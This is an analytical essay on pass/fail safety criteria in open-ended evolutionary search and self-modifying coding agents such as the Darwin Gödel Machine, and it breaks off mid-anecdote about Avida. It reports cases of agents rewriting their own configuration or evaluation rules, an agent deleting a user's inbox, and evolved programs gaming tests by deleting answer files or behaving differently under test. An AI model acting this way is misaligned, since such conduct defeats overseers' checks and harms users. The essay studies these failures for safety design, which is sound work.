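A run starts with at least three seed models, for example one tuned for mathematics, one for code and one for general use. All of them must descend from the same base model, or merging won't work. The program keeps up to 16 models as possible parents and up to 250 tasks. Each of the 50 generations has four steps:

1. The program merges pairs of parents to make eight new models. It works out how each parent's weights differ from the base model's and adds a weighted mix of the differences to the base. Mutation then adds some noise.
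2. It runs the new models on the tasks and records which ones each model solves.
3. It discards any new model that produces gibberish.
4. It ranks the remaining new models together with the current parents and keeps the top 16.

Every five generations, a larger "scientist" model writes new tasks, each with a question, an answer and a short program that marks responses. It starts from an existing task and makes it harder, easier or just different, depending on how many models can solve it. The search drops tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, and the scientist attempts its own tasks and corrects faulty ones. Finally, the search removes any task that no model solved and restores its parent task.

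The ranking in step 4 rewards models for solving tasks that better models fail. Suppose there are four tasks. Model A solves the first three, B solves the first two, and C solves only the fourth. A stays because it solves the most. B adds nothing to A, so its score is zero. C solves one task in four that neither A nor B can solve, so it outranks B although it solves fewer tasks. (The real score also gives more weight to tasks that many models fail.)

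AC/DC therefore uses a minimal criterion followed by competition. Models that pass the gibberish test compete by solving more tasks, or different ones, and writing more coherently than the test requires gives them no advantage.

### What the two filters remove

Merging can damage a model so badly that it no longer writes coherent text. To filter out these degenerate models, Dai and colleagues use another language model to check whether a new model's answers to three random tasks are coherent. They argue more generally that minimal criteria keep out unwanted results while leaving the search free to explore.

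The filter checks only three answers, so it can remove badly broken models but will miss many that write gibberish only occasionally. If one incoherent answer is enough to fail a model, a model that writes gibberish on half of all tasks still passes one time in eight, and one that does so on a tenth of tasks passes 73 per cent of the time.

The filter for impossible tasks is part of quality control. It works like MCC's rule for mazes and has the same drawback, because it removes a task that the next generation might have solved. Putting the parent task back limits the loss, since the scientist can try again from there. Keeping an impossible task would mostly waste computation, because a task that no model solves can't change how the program ranks the models.

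AC/DC's test for models is looser than MCC's test for navigators, which had to solve at least one maze. A language model can pass the gibberish filter without solving any task, though it will then rank low. In AC/DC, only the tasks have to pass a test that depends on the other population, the models.

The surviving tasks seem sound. Three experts reviewed 47 of them and rated 97.8 per cent correct. That result reflects every checking step, including the scientist's corrections, so it is only weak evidence of how well the impossible-task filter works alone.

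### Results with and without the filters

Dai and colleagues mainly measure coverage, the percentage of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. After a run, they pick three or eight evolved models that together solve the most of the system's own tasks, then test the group on eight outside benchmarks. These are the average differences in coverage over four families of models, in percentage points:

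| AC/DC compared with | Three models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Three hand-picked expert models, asked once each | +3.99 | Not in this comparison |
| The general seed model, asked as many times | +2.45 | +2.04 |
| One large model of the same family, asked once | +2.68 | +10.19 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | −4.52 | +2.99 |

Coverage gives the group an advantage because its eight models get eight chances to be right, compared with one for the large model. When Dai and colleagues chose a single answer from the eight, the group scored 0.25 points below the large model on average and 7.17 below GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

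Asking the general seed model eight times is a fairer comparison, but most of the evolved group's gain over it comes from one family, DeepSeek, where the gain is 7.04 points. The other three families average about 0.4. Dai and colleagues also tried asking the three expert models eight times in total, which beat the evolved group by 0.4 to 2.7 points in every family except DeepSeek. They object that somebody had to choose by hand how often to ask each expert. That is true, but making that choice is much less work than evolving new models.

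They tested the system without its gibberish filter on one family, Qwen 2:

| Version | Coverage, three models | Coverage, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| No gibberish filter | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| Ranking by number of tasks solved only | 58.36 | 67.82 |
| All tested components removed | 58.46 | 61.98 |

(The paper's main text swaps the losses for the second and third rows.) With three models, removing the filter lowered the score as much as removing everything. With eight, it lowered the score by 0.88 points, perhaps because one poor model matters less in a larger group. The smaller loss could also be noise. The full system averages 61.5 and 69.4 on the same seven benchmarks in the paper's main results, so its score differs by up to 0.7 points between tables. The evidence for the filter is fairly good for small groups and weak for larger ones.

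These experiments include no run without only the impossible-task filter, so its contribution is unknown.

A filter also can't create good candidates when merging produces few. With Llama 3 models, the evolved group of eight covered 61.44 per cent of questions, compared with 65.53 per cent for the general model asked eight times. Dai and colleagues attribute this to seed models that merge badly and produce offspring prone to degraded answers.

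### How an agent enters the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that give a language model tools and instructions for working on software. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with experiments. The agents rewrite the code around the language model, which stays fixed.

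The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each of 80 iterations adds at most one more:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
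4. The program runs the child on ten benchmark tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The entry rule contains no minimum benchmark score. In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, a child that scores below its parent enters like any other, although they introduce the method as one that requires evidence of better performance. Score thresholds apply only later, to select which agents are tested on more tasks.

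This leniency mattered in the main run, where two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that admitted only improvements would have excluded both stepping stones.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, 51.3 per cent of the agents generated (about 41 out of 80) could still edit code. In two weakened versions of the system, the figure was 32.5 per cent with the same test. As in Chromaria, the pass rate depended on the parents as well as the test.

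Zhang and colleagues discard broken agents because an agent that can't edit code can't modify itself. But another agent in the archive could repair it. In one of the weakened versions, the original agent makes all the edits, so even broken agents could in principle have offspring, but that version still discards them. No experiment shows how keeping them would affect the search.

### How the benchmark score steers the search afterwards

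Once an agent is in the archive, its score affects how often it becomes a parent. If $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that have few working children so far. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. In an invented archive of four agents, the chances would be:

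| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 65% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 13% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 16% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 6% |

The agent that solves 30 per cent is slightly more likely to be picked than the better one that already has four working children. Every agent with a less than perfect score has some chance of being picked, but the chances can differ widely. If two agents have the same number of children, one that solves half the tasks is about 75 times as likely to be picked as one that solves none.

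The formula counts a child only if it works, so an agent whose children all fail keeps its full bonus. The program then goes on picking that agent as if it had no children.

The benchmark also influences which changes the parents make. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyses the released logs and reports that each change starts from a task the parent failed or, on SWE-bench, sometimes from a general fault such as submitting empty solutions. So the entry test is a minimal criterion, while the benchmark acts as an objective function that guides both the choice of parents and the changes they make.

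Over the 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The score reached only 39.7 per cent when the program always picked the highest scorer as the parent, and 23 per cent when it kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent. On Polyglot, a second benchmark that covers several programming languages, the corresponding results were 38, 30 and 14 per cent.

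These comparisons support keeping an archive and giving weaker agents a chance. They don't measure the value of the entry test, because every version used it. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so Zhang and colleagues checked repeatability only on Polyglot. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the eight-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

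### Successors and a stricter alternative

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) changes how the search picks parents. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the program judges an agent by the success of its whole family of descendants. For each family, it draws a random number from a distribution based on the family's success rate, then expands the family with the highest draw. Families with few results have wider distributions, so they still get tried. This scores agents as stepping stones, because an agent that performs poorly itself can rank high if its descendants do well.

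*Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's growing archive but also lets agents rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. If such a system picked parents at random from its archive, the entry test would be the only form of selection. A weak agent that still worked would become a parent as often as a strong one, which may be why the Darwin Gödel Machine also uses the benchmark score to choose parents.

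A pass/fail rule can also require improvement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only when there is strong statistical evidence that it raises performance on a chosen objective. They also limit the risk of error over a whole run. With a limit of 5 per cent, for example, the first test might have a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 1.25 per cent, halving each time. The chance that the system ever accepts a useless change then stays below 5 per cent, however many it tests.

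Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this control requires more testing and misses some real improvements. Their rule is also not a minimal criterion, although it only accepts or rejects changes. Each accepted change raises the standard for the next, so the system moves towards its objective. The rule would have rejected both of the weaker ancestors in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage.

### Tests of function and safeguards outside selection

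| System | Pass/fail test | What the search optimises besides | Does the test concern safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC/DC, models | Writes coherent answers to three tasks | Solving many tasks, especially those that better models fail | No |
| AC/DC, tasks | At least one model solves it, after checks for novelty and faults | Nothing directly, though the scientist adjusts difficulty | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Runs and can still edit code | Benchmark score, with a bonus for few working children | No |
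| Statistical Gödel Machine | Strong evidence of improvement | The same objective, through the test itself | Only if the chosen objective measures safety |

The minimal criteria in AC/DC and the Darwin Gödel Machine check only that a candidate functions. A model that gives clear instructions for a crime passes the gibberish filter, and an agent that writes insecure code passes the editing test. Benchmark gains don't by themselves establish safety either, a point that *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) makes about archive-based systems in general.

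Zhang and colleagues put their safety measures outside the selection rule. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its network access and protects the host computer, and each run had a time limit. People monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and the archive recorded every agent's ancestry so anyone could trace a change back to its source. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

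A sandbox, like the outer wall of the maze in the novelty search experiments, blocks a move without preventing the candidate that tried it from reproducing. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden server, the sandbox stops the attempt, but the agent can still edit code, so it enters the archive and may become a parent. If something in its code caused the attempt, its children may inherit that code. A minimal criterion that failed agents for such attempts would prevent them from reproducing, at least when the test detected the attempts.

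The separation is incomplete. An agent that regularly runs out of time will solve fewer tasks, so the time limit indirectly lowers its chance of becoming a parent. People who monitor a run can also stop it or delete an agent. But the first effect is accidental and the second depends on somebody noticing a problem, so neither is a stated requirement that every parent has to meet.

Outside safeguards limit the damage even from a candidate that nobody has recognised as dangerous. A selection test can't do this, because it acts only after a candidate has run. The two therefore complement each other, and a sandbox would still be necessary if the entry rule included a safety test.

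Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour from one generation to the next. They suggest adding safety properties to the evaluation. Adding another test to the program would be easy. In Watts, a software framework for open-ended learning (Dharna, Summers and colleagues, 2022), the minimal criterion is already a separate module that a researcher can replace without rewriting the rest.

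The agents would also have to be unable to change the test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the rules for entering the archive or choosing parents. *Hyperagents* points out that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including how it evaluates agents. An agent in such a system could weaken a safety test by editing its code. Zhang and colleagues propose exploring a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. A safety criterion would have to go in that part.

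## Writing a safety requirement as a pass/fail test

The case for putting a safety test in a search's selection rule has three premises:

1. Safety is often a limit to stay within, not a quantity to maximise.
2. A pass/fail test gives a search no reward for pushing a flawed measure of safety to extremes.
3. Everything inside the limit stays open, so the search can keep producing new kinds of things.

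### Is safety a limit?

Engineers often write safety requirements as pass/fail tests. *When Openness Fails* (2025) describes system safety, an established discipline in aerospace and car design, as preventing losses partly by enforcing constraints such as a required braking distance. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used similar limits in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, where they trained a simulated two-armed robot to handle a box. They counted a state as unsafe if a joint went beyond 95 per cent of its range or turned faster than 10 radians per second, if a contact force on the robot reached 100 newtons, if a hand moved faster than 2 metres per second, or if the box left the robot's reach. A limit on contact force suits this task better than a goal of minimising it, because the robot could meet that goal by never touching the box.

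Hamidi and Deacon give a formal reason for not including such limits in a single reward. Suppose the foraging animal from the first section, with its 2 per cent daily risk of death and its budget of 1 per cent, earns one unit of food for each day's foraging. If the reward subtracts $\lambda$ times the risk, a day's foraging is worth $1 - 0.02\lambda$. The best policy is then to forage every day if $\lambda$ is below 50 and never if it is above 50. The budget allows the animal to forage at most half the time, but no value of $\lambda$ makes doing so better than both foraging every day and never foraging.

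But many harms have no natural cut-off. A little more pollution is a little worse at every level, so the designer has to set a limit, and the test then treats a candidate just under the limit the same as one far below it.

A limit on each candidate also doesn't limit the total. Sheth and colleagues call something a system produces, $A$, acceptably safe at time $t$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t] \le \epsilon,$$

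where $h$ measures harm, $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by then, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable risk. Suppose $\epsilon$ allows each candidate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. A search that runs 500,000 candidates, as each run of the 2010 experiments could, may then cause 50 accidents although every candidate was within the limit. An open-ended search has no final count, so no fixed $\epsilon$ bounds the total. The designer could lower $\epsilon$ as the search goes on, but small risks are expensive to check. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that one candidate's risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an accident.

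### Satisficing and quantilizers

Suppose a search rewards robots for keeping away from people, and measures the distance with the robot's own camera. A robot that points its camera at the ceiling never sees anyone and gets the best possible score. If the search instead uses a pass/fail test, in which the camera must never show a person within a metre, a robot that walks round people also passes, so the test gives the first robot no advantage.

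This is the appeal of what Herbert Simon called satisficing, accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Hamidi and Deacon see minimal criteria as a way to put his idea into practice. Satisficing removes the incentive to go to extremes but doesn't rule them out. The robot with its camera on the ceiling is also good enough, and the rule doesn't specify which acceptable option to take.

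Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more precise rule, the quantilizer. Her abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the trades that ordinary traders make. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No trade can then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among ordinary traders, which gives a bound on any harm $h$ that the ranking ignores:

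$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[h].$$

If one ordinary trade in 100,000 would crash the market and $q$ is 0.1, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades. An agent that maximises profit would crash the market every time if that were the most profitable trade. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that users can adjust the fraction $q$ to suit their tolerance for risk, since a smaller $q$ makes the quantilizer more effective but more dangerous.

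If only the top tenth of candidates would pass a test, drawing candidates at random until one passes is quantilizing with $q = 0.1$. Taylor's bound would therefore apply to a minimal criterion if the search drew each candidate independently from a safe base distribution.

In an evolutionary search, the effect of a pass/fail test can compound because candidates descend from earlier ones that passed. Suppose half of the candidates pass in each generation. After one generation, a line of descent can be at most twice as likely as it would be without the test. After 20 generations, it can be up to about a million times as likely. The real increase may be small, but such a loose upper bound offers little reassurance. The number of draws also matters. A quantilizer that picks one action will probably avoid a rare disaster, but a search that runs half a million candidates will probably hit one.

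Novelty weakens the analogy further. A quantilizer is safe because it mostly picks ordinary actions, but minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS) favours the most unusual of the candidates that pass. It could favour the camera trick because no other robot behaves that way. The trick may also spread without a preference for novelty, since a robot that sees nobody passes every time and so do its offspring. A robot that uses the trick is a false pass, a candidate that passes without having the property the test was meant to secure.

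A pass/fail threshold does not itself push the search towards extremes, which is an advantage over a safety score that the search tries to raise. Reproduction and novelty can still lead the search to extremes.

### How much variety does a safety limit cost?

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems face a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, a platform for software agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. The example suggests that safety work can fall behind rapid growth, but doesn't show that this is unavoidable.

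A limit can only shrink the set of permitted candidates, but no search visits that whole set, so a search that spends less time on forbidden candidates might find more variety among the permitted ones. The most relevant experiments come from skill discovery, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a range of behaviours without being given a specific task.

Kim and colleagues ran 16,000 copies of their two-armed robot in parallel. The training rewarded skills that moved objects in different ways, subject to a cap $\epsilon$ on the probability of an unsafe state. A second network, the safety critic, estimated the chance of future failure, and the program adjusted a penalty weight during training to hold that estimate near the cap. This addresses the usual complaint against penalties, that someone has to guess the weight in advance.

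A lower cap gave safer skills, as expected. The reward for discovering skills did not correlate significantly with the safety rate, so in this task safety seemed to reduce variety little or not at all. Kim and colleagues doubt that this would hold for other robots and limits, and their reward is only an indirect measure of how many kinds of skill the robot has. When they later used the skills to turn and move the box to set positions, the robot also learned faster with the safe repertoire than with an unconstrained one. They suggest that the limits left fewer useless actions to try.

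*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) found a clearer trade-off. Its agent starts in the middle of a round room with four hazardous patches. The agent's reward is a variety score plus a safety-related score weighted by $\alpha$. The safety-related score comes from preferences for routes that go far and avoid the patches. In most experiments, a formula supplied these preferences in place of a human judge. Raising $\alpha$ made the skills safer but reduced how much of the room they covered.

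They then had a controller use the learned skills to reach 1,000 random goals, without telling it where the hazards were:

| How the method learned its skills | Goals reached | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variety only (LSD) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety plus weighted preferences (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| True score first, then variety (SMERL) | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| Learned preferences first, then variety (SMERL+PbRL) | 68.9% | 3.9 |

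Adding the weighted preferences cut the safety cost by 44 per cent and lost only one goal in a hundred. But the agent still crossed hazards, because a weighted sum lets enough variety offset some danger. A pass/fail test on the whole route would not allow that trade-off, although Hussonnois and colleagues didn't try one.

The two methods in the lower rows first find behaviour that scores close to the maximum and then diversify it, and they covered much less of the room. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a four-legged robot in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*. Their method, URSA, covered four times as many combinations of joint angles as the methods it was compared with, one of which required every skill to be nearly optimal. Both results suggest that requiring near-best performance removes a lot of variety, which gives some support for requiring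 only that a candidate stay within a limit.

URSA is also the closest of these systems to MCNS. It stores up to 4,096 skills and admits only features of states in a safe set, which the designers defined by hand as states where the robot is upright. Once the store is full, each new entry replaces the entry closest to its nearest neighbour, so the remaining entries spread out. A robot gets no extra credit for being more upright than the safe set requires. However, a separate reward encourages forward movement, and the methods URSA was compared with seek variety in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate any loss caused by the safety limit.

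Some researchers require resemblance to known behaviour instead. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) seeks diverse skills that each imitate an expert to a set degree, and Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a distance $\epsilon$ of known safe behaviours. This is attractive when nobody can describe the hazards, but it suits open-ended search badly. If the set of safe behaviours stays fixed, the search runs out of new things to find. If each accepted candidate joins the set, a hundred steps can take the search up to $100\epsilon$ from anything a person checked. A limit on contact force avoids both problems because it applies to any kind of machine.

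### Which hazards can a test detect?

Sheth and colleagues stress that nobody can list an open-ended system's failures in advance, because its products become harder to predict over time. This matters less if the test measures an effect, since a force sensor can register 100 newtons even if nobody foresaw the robot that applied the force.

| Hazard | What the test can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
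| Collision | Contact force throughout the trial | Situations that the trial didn't include |
| Forbidden action | A log of files and servers used | The same effect by another route |
| Resource use | Time, memory or money spent | The total over many candidates |
| Later misuse | Almost nothing | Who will use the candidate, and for what |
| Delayed effects | Anything that happens in a longer trial | Whatever happens after the trial ends |
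| Combinations and descendants | A sample of them | The great majority |

Even a test for collisions has to cover the whole trial. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) limits a robot's skills to regions of the environment that people prefer, so that a cooking robot, for instance, doesn't learn to harm someone with a kitchen knife. When Hussonnois and colleagues tried this method in their room with the hazardous patches, the learned skills ended in safe places, but some took unsafe routes to get there.

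Delayed effects are harder to test for because someone has to choose when the trial ends. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed earlier text and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The agent would have passed a short trial that ended before its memory was full.

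System safety treats safety as a property of a whole system, so testing each behaviour separately can miss dangerous combinations. For example, two robots that each keep to a safe speed can still trap someone between them. Kim and colleagues did test skills in sequence, training the robot on random sequences of three skills, each lasting 100 time steps, and then varying the timing. Switching skills more or less often hardly changed the safety rate. Running the robot for longer than in training gradually lowered the rate, although it stayed above 90 per cent. Any small, constant risk per step would have that effect, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the length of the trial.

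Descendants are less of a worry while the search is running, because each one is tested. Sheth and colleagues define certification as failing when one product is within the acceptable risk and a later one exceeds it. That is a good objection to approving a whole system once, but a search with a minimal criterion tests every later candidate, and some are expected to fail. Descendants become more of a worry when a candidate leaves the search and keeps changing, because its later versions are no longer tested.

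### Testing before the harm is done

An ordinary minimal criterion prevents a dangerous candidate from having offspring, but only after the program has run it. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the harder problem of finding desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. They ask how far this is possible, and what it would take to do it with a given level of confidence.

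They proposed two benchmarks for it in 2020 but ran neither. In the more elaborate one, the search gets a list of niches to fill and a list of forbidden ones. It must find high-scoring solutions for the first list without ever finding one for the second, perhaps by using information about how the niches relate in meaning. In the simpler one, novelty search must find as many new policies (ways of controlling the robot) as possible without ever running one that hits a wall.

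MCNS with a rule against hitting walls would fail this benchmark at its first crash, no matter how well the rule filtered parents. If each new candidate crashes with probability $p$, the chance of running $N$ of them without a crash is $(1-p)^N$. For a 50% chance of running 500,000 candidates without a crash, $p$ has to be about 1.4 in a million.

The search therefore needs a way to predict crashes and reject candidates before they run. Suppose one in ten offspring would crash, and a predictor catches 99 per cent of those without rejecting any safe ones. About one in 900 of the candidates that run will still crash, or more than 500 over the whole search. Real predictors will also reject some safe candidates, each of which is a possible stepping stone.

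A predictor also needs training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) trains one to recognise where a constraint lies, which requires enough examples of behaviour that violates it. Prediction is particularly hard in open-ended search, because selecting for novelty favours the candidates that least resemble the predictor's training examples.

A simulation is the obvious place to collect crashes. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest, for a different purpose, using two simulations, a less accurate one for training and a more accurate one as a stand-in for the real world. They mention changing some physical constants in POET's obstacle courses as a simple way to make the second. The same arrangement would suit selective discovery. The search could crash freely in the first simulation, and the experimenter would count crashes only in the second. How much the experimenter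 could learn about a real robot from that count would depend on how much the physics differed between the two simulations.

URSA does something like this on a real robot. It learns a model of the robot's movements from real experience and trains the controller mostly inside that model, so many falls can be predicted ones rather than real ones. It also learns to estimate the future safety cost of each skill, and training has to keep that estimate at or below zero. But URSA checks whether a state can enter the store of skills only after the robot has been in that state. Unsafe states also stay in the model's training data, which makes sense because a model trained without any falls would predict them poorly.

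The constraint on future cost can let safe steps offset a fall, depending on how the designer sets the costs. URSA adds up expected costs over time and allows a safe state to have a cost of zero or less. If every safe state has a cost of $-1$ and every fallen state $+10$, eleven safe steps outweigh one fallen step (ignoring the smaller weight on later steps). Setting the cost of every safe state to zero prevents this.

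When nobody can reliably predict what a candidate will do, the remaining option is to block the harmful action while the candidate runs, as a sandbox or a robot's emergency stop does. The criterion can then fail any candidate that attempted it.

### Candidates that do nothing

A robot that stands still never hits a wall, so it passes a criterion that covers only safety. Most of its offspring pass too, because there is little they could do wrong. The hypothetical robot from the first section, which also stood still, took over its population this way.

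Hussonnois and colleagues also trained five simulated robots in a square room with hazards. For three of them, the car, the dog and the ant, the method that seeks only variety failed to learn useful ways of moving. Its skills covered little of the room and incurred little safety cost. Someone who looked only at that cost might have mistaken the failure to learn for careful behavior.

A safety test therefore needs to be paired with a function test, and both should apply to the same trial. If they apply to separate trials, a robot can pass by standing still in the first and moving recklessly in the second. Among the five invented robots, requiring them to stay upright and cover at least two metres in the same trial would admit the faster shuffler and the strider and exclude the stander. The function test should also stay a threshold, because rewarding every extra metre would bring back the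 pressure to take risks that the safety limit was supposed to contain.

Choosing what function to require is harder when the search is supposed to produce kinds of things nobody has thought of. Requiring a robot to cover two metres would exclude a useful one that works on the spot. A more general requirement is that the candidate change something in its surroundings, as Chromaria's creatures do when they settle. Rewarding novelty also helps, since candidates that do nothing all behave alike and soon stop counting as new. But it won't exclude them entirely, and a robot that twitches in a new way each time may still earn a high novelty score.

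### Fixing the standard from outside

The limit in a safety requirement has to come from something outside the search, such as how much force injures a person. A threshold that follows the population's median won't work, and neither will a test supplied by a second evolving population, because both can get easier to pass as the candidates get worse.

Sheth and colleagues argue that fixed limits may stop working as the agents and their environment change. They suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system and adjust their thresholds as it explores, though they also see a place for rules that should never be broken.

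The two ideas conflict less if the designer separates the limit from the way of measuring it. The limit might stay at 100 newtons of force on a person throughout the search. The measurements have to change with the robot's body, because a robot that evolves a third arm can do harm in places the original sensors don't cover. An automatic overseer could be allowed to add sensors and test situations, while only people outside the run could remove a test or raise the limit.

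When the test changes, the program should apply the new version to every candidate that may still become a parent. Some searches keep an archive indefinitely, and an old candidate has passed only the tests that existed when it entered.

The candidates must not be able to change the standard. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in its behaviour for two weeks. If the file had contained the agent's safety rules, the agent could have rewritten its own limits.

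### From the designer's aim to the agent's motives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can differ in an open-ended search. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes to get, which normally includes not causing harm. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm selects for. The *agent incentives* are what the evolved agents pursue, if they can learn. In biology, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, while the agent incentives include hunger, which once kept people alive and now contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

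| Level | In a search for safe walking robots | Can the criterion affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's aim | Robots that don't hurt people | No, the designer has to translate it into a test |
| Search's incentives | Contact force below 100 newtons in the trial, plus novelty | Yes, it is one of them |
| Agent's own incentives | Perhaps avoiding anything that looks like a person | Only through behaviour during the trial |

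Ecoffet and colleagues think safety may be harder to achieve in open-ended search than in ordinary optimisation because the incentives in open-ended search are so indirect. Rewarding novelty, for example, relies on a guess that novelty will eventually lead to something valuable. A safety criterion is much more direct because it writes part of the designer's aim into the selection rule, though it can still express that aim badly, for instance by measuring force in the wrong place.

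Selecting on behaviour can change an animal's temperament as well as what it does in a test. Ecoffet and colleagues mention foxes that breeders made tame in only 30 generations. But selection doesn't settle which motive produces the behaviour. A robot that never hits a wall in training may have learned to avoid walls, or to avoid white surfaces because all the walls were white. Either robot would pass equally often in training, but the one that avoids white surfaces could later run into a glass door.

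Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that much of what people value, including justice, creativity and love, came from humans pursuing ends other than reproduction, so it may even be desirable for evolved agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. But an agent that can do this could also abandon the motive that kept it within a safety limit. A designer who releases such an agent therefore can't rely on a past test result, and needs to keep testing the agent or enforce the limit from outside.

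## Unsafe candidates that pass, and how to audit for them

Almost any test will let some unsafe candidates through, as the rule about the robot's camera did. A search with an objective function tends to settle on one kind of behaviour, so it may never find most of the unsafe candidates that would pass, though if it settles on an unsafe kind, it will exploit the test's mistake thoroughly. Minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS) rewards novelty, so it works through as many kinds of passing behaviour as it can reach. It rewards kinds the designer never imagined as much as any others, and the test is more likely to be wrong about those because the designer wrote it with ordinary candidates in mind.

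### Forty unsafe kinds in a hundred

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that passing behaviours fall into 100 kinds, 60 safe and 40 unsafe, but that the unsafe kinds are so rare that they make up only 1 per cent of randomly generated candidates that pass. Judged on those candidates, the test would look quite good. A search that used the same test but filled all 100 kinds evenly would end with 40 per cent unsafe candidates.

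The test is the same in both cases, but the search changes how much each of its mistakes counts. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of random passers, and a fraction $u_i$ of its members is unsafe, the unsafe shares are

$$R_{\text{random}} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i u_i, \qquad R_{\text{even}} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} u_i.$$

An average unsafe kind holds 0.025 per cent of random passers. Even filling raises that to 1 per cent, which is forty times as much. The result depends on several assumptions, and changing one at a time gives very different answers:

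| Assumption | Unsafe share after the search |
|---|---|
| The search fills all 100 kinds evenly, and every member of an unsafe kind is unsafe | 40% |
| The search reaches only 10 of the 40 unsafe kinds | 14% |
| Only half the members of each unsafe kind are unsafe | 20% |
| The behaviour description can't tell the unsafe kinds apart, so they count as one | 1.6% |
| The only unsafe kind is a common one that holds 40% of random passers | 1% |

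In the last case, a divergent search is safer than random generation because it spends little effort on kinds it has already covered. The danger comes from mistakes spread over many rare kinds. A cruder behaviour description would reduce the unsafe share if it happened to merge those kinds, but it would probably also merge safe kinds that must stay distinct for novelty search to work.

Assuming that a search fills the space evenly is also a simplification. In a search that doesn't reward novelty, such as Chromaria's, a single kind of unsafe candidate could take over if its offspring reliably pass and are unsafe in the same way.

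### Programs that kept to the letter of the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolved programs surprised them. Several concern GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each one by how many tests it passes. In one case, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

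Another evolved program deleted the files that contained the correct answers. The test was written so that, with those files missing, it gave perfect scores to that program and to all its peers, which were still broken. A single candidate that can access the test's files can therefore cause the rest of the population to pass falsely.

The GenProg researchers eventually got working repairs by patching their tests, but patching did not work for some physicists who used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution first put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched their model to forbid this, evolution found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

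Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common false passes are. Also, in most of the stories the search optimized a score rather than applying a pass/fail test.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

One of the anecdotes does involve a pass/fail test. Charles Ofria, a developer of the artificial world Avida, wanted to study how its self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. The programs could also copy themselves faster by performing certain computations, and he wanted to keep that advantage out of the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and kept it otherwise.

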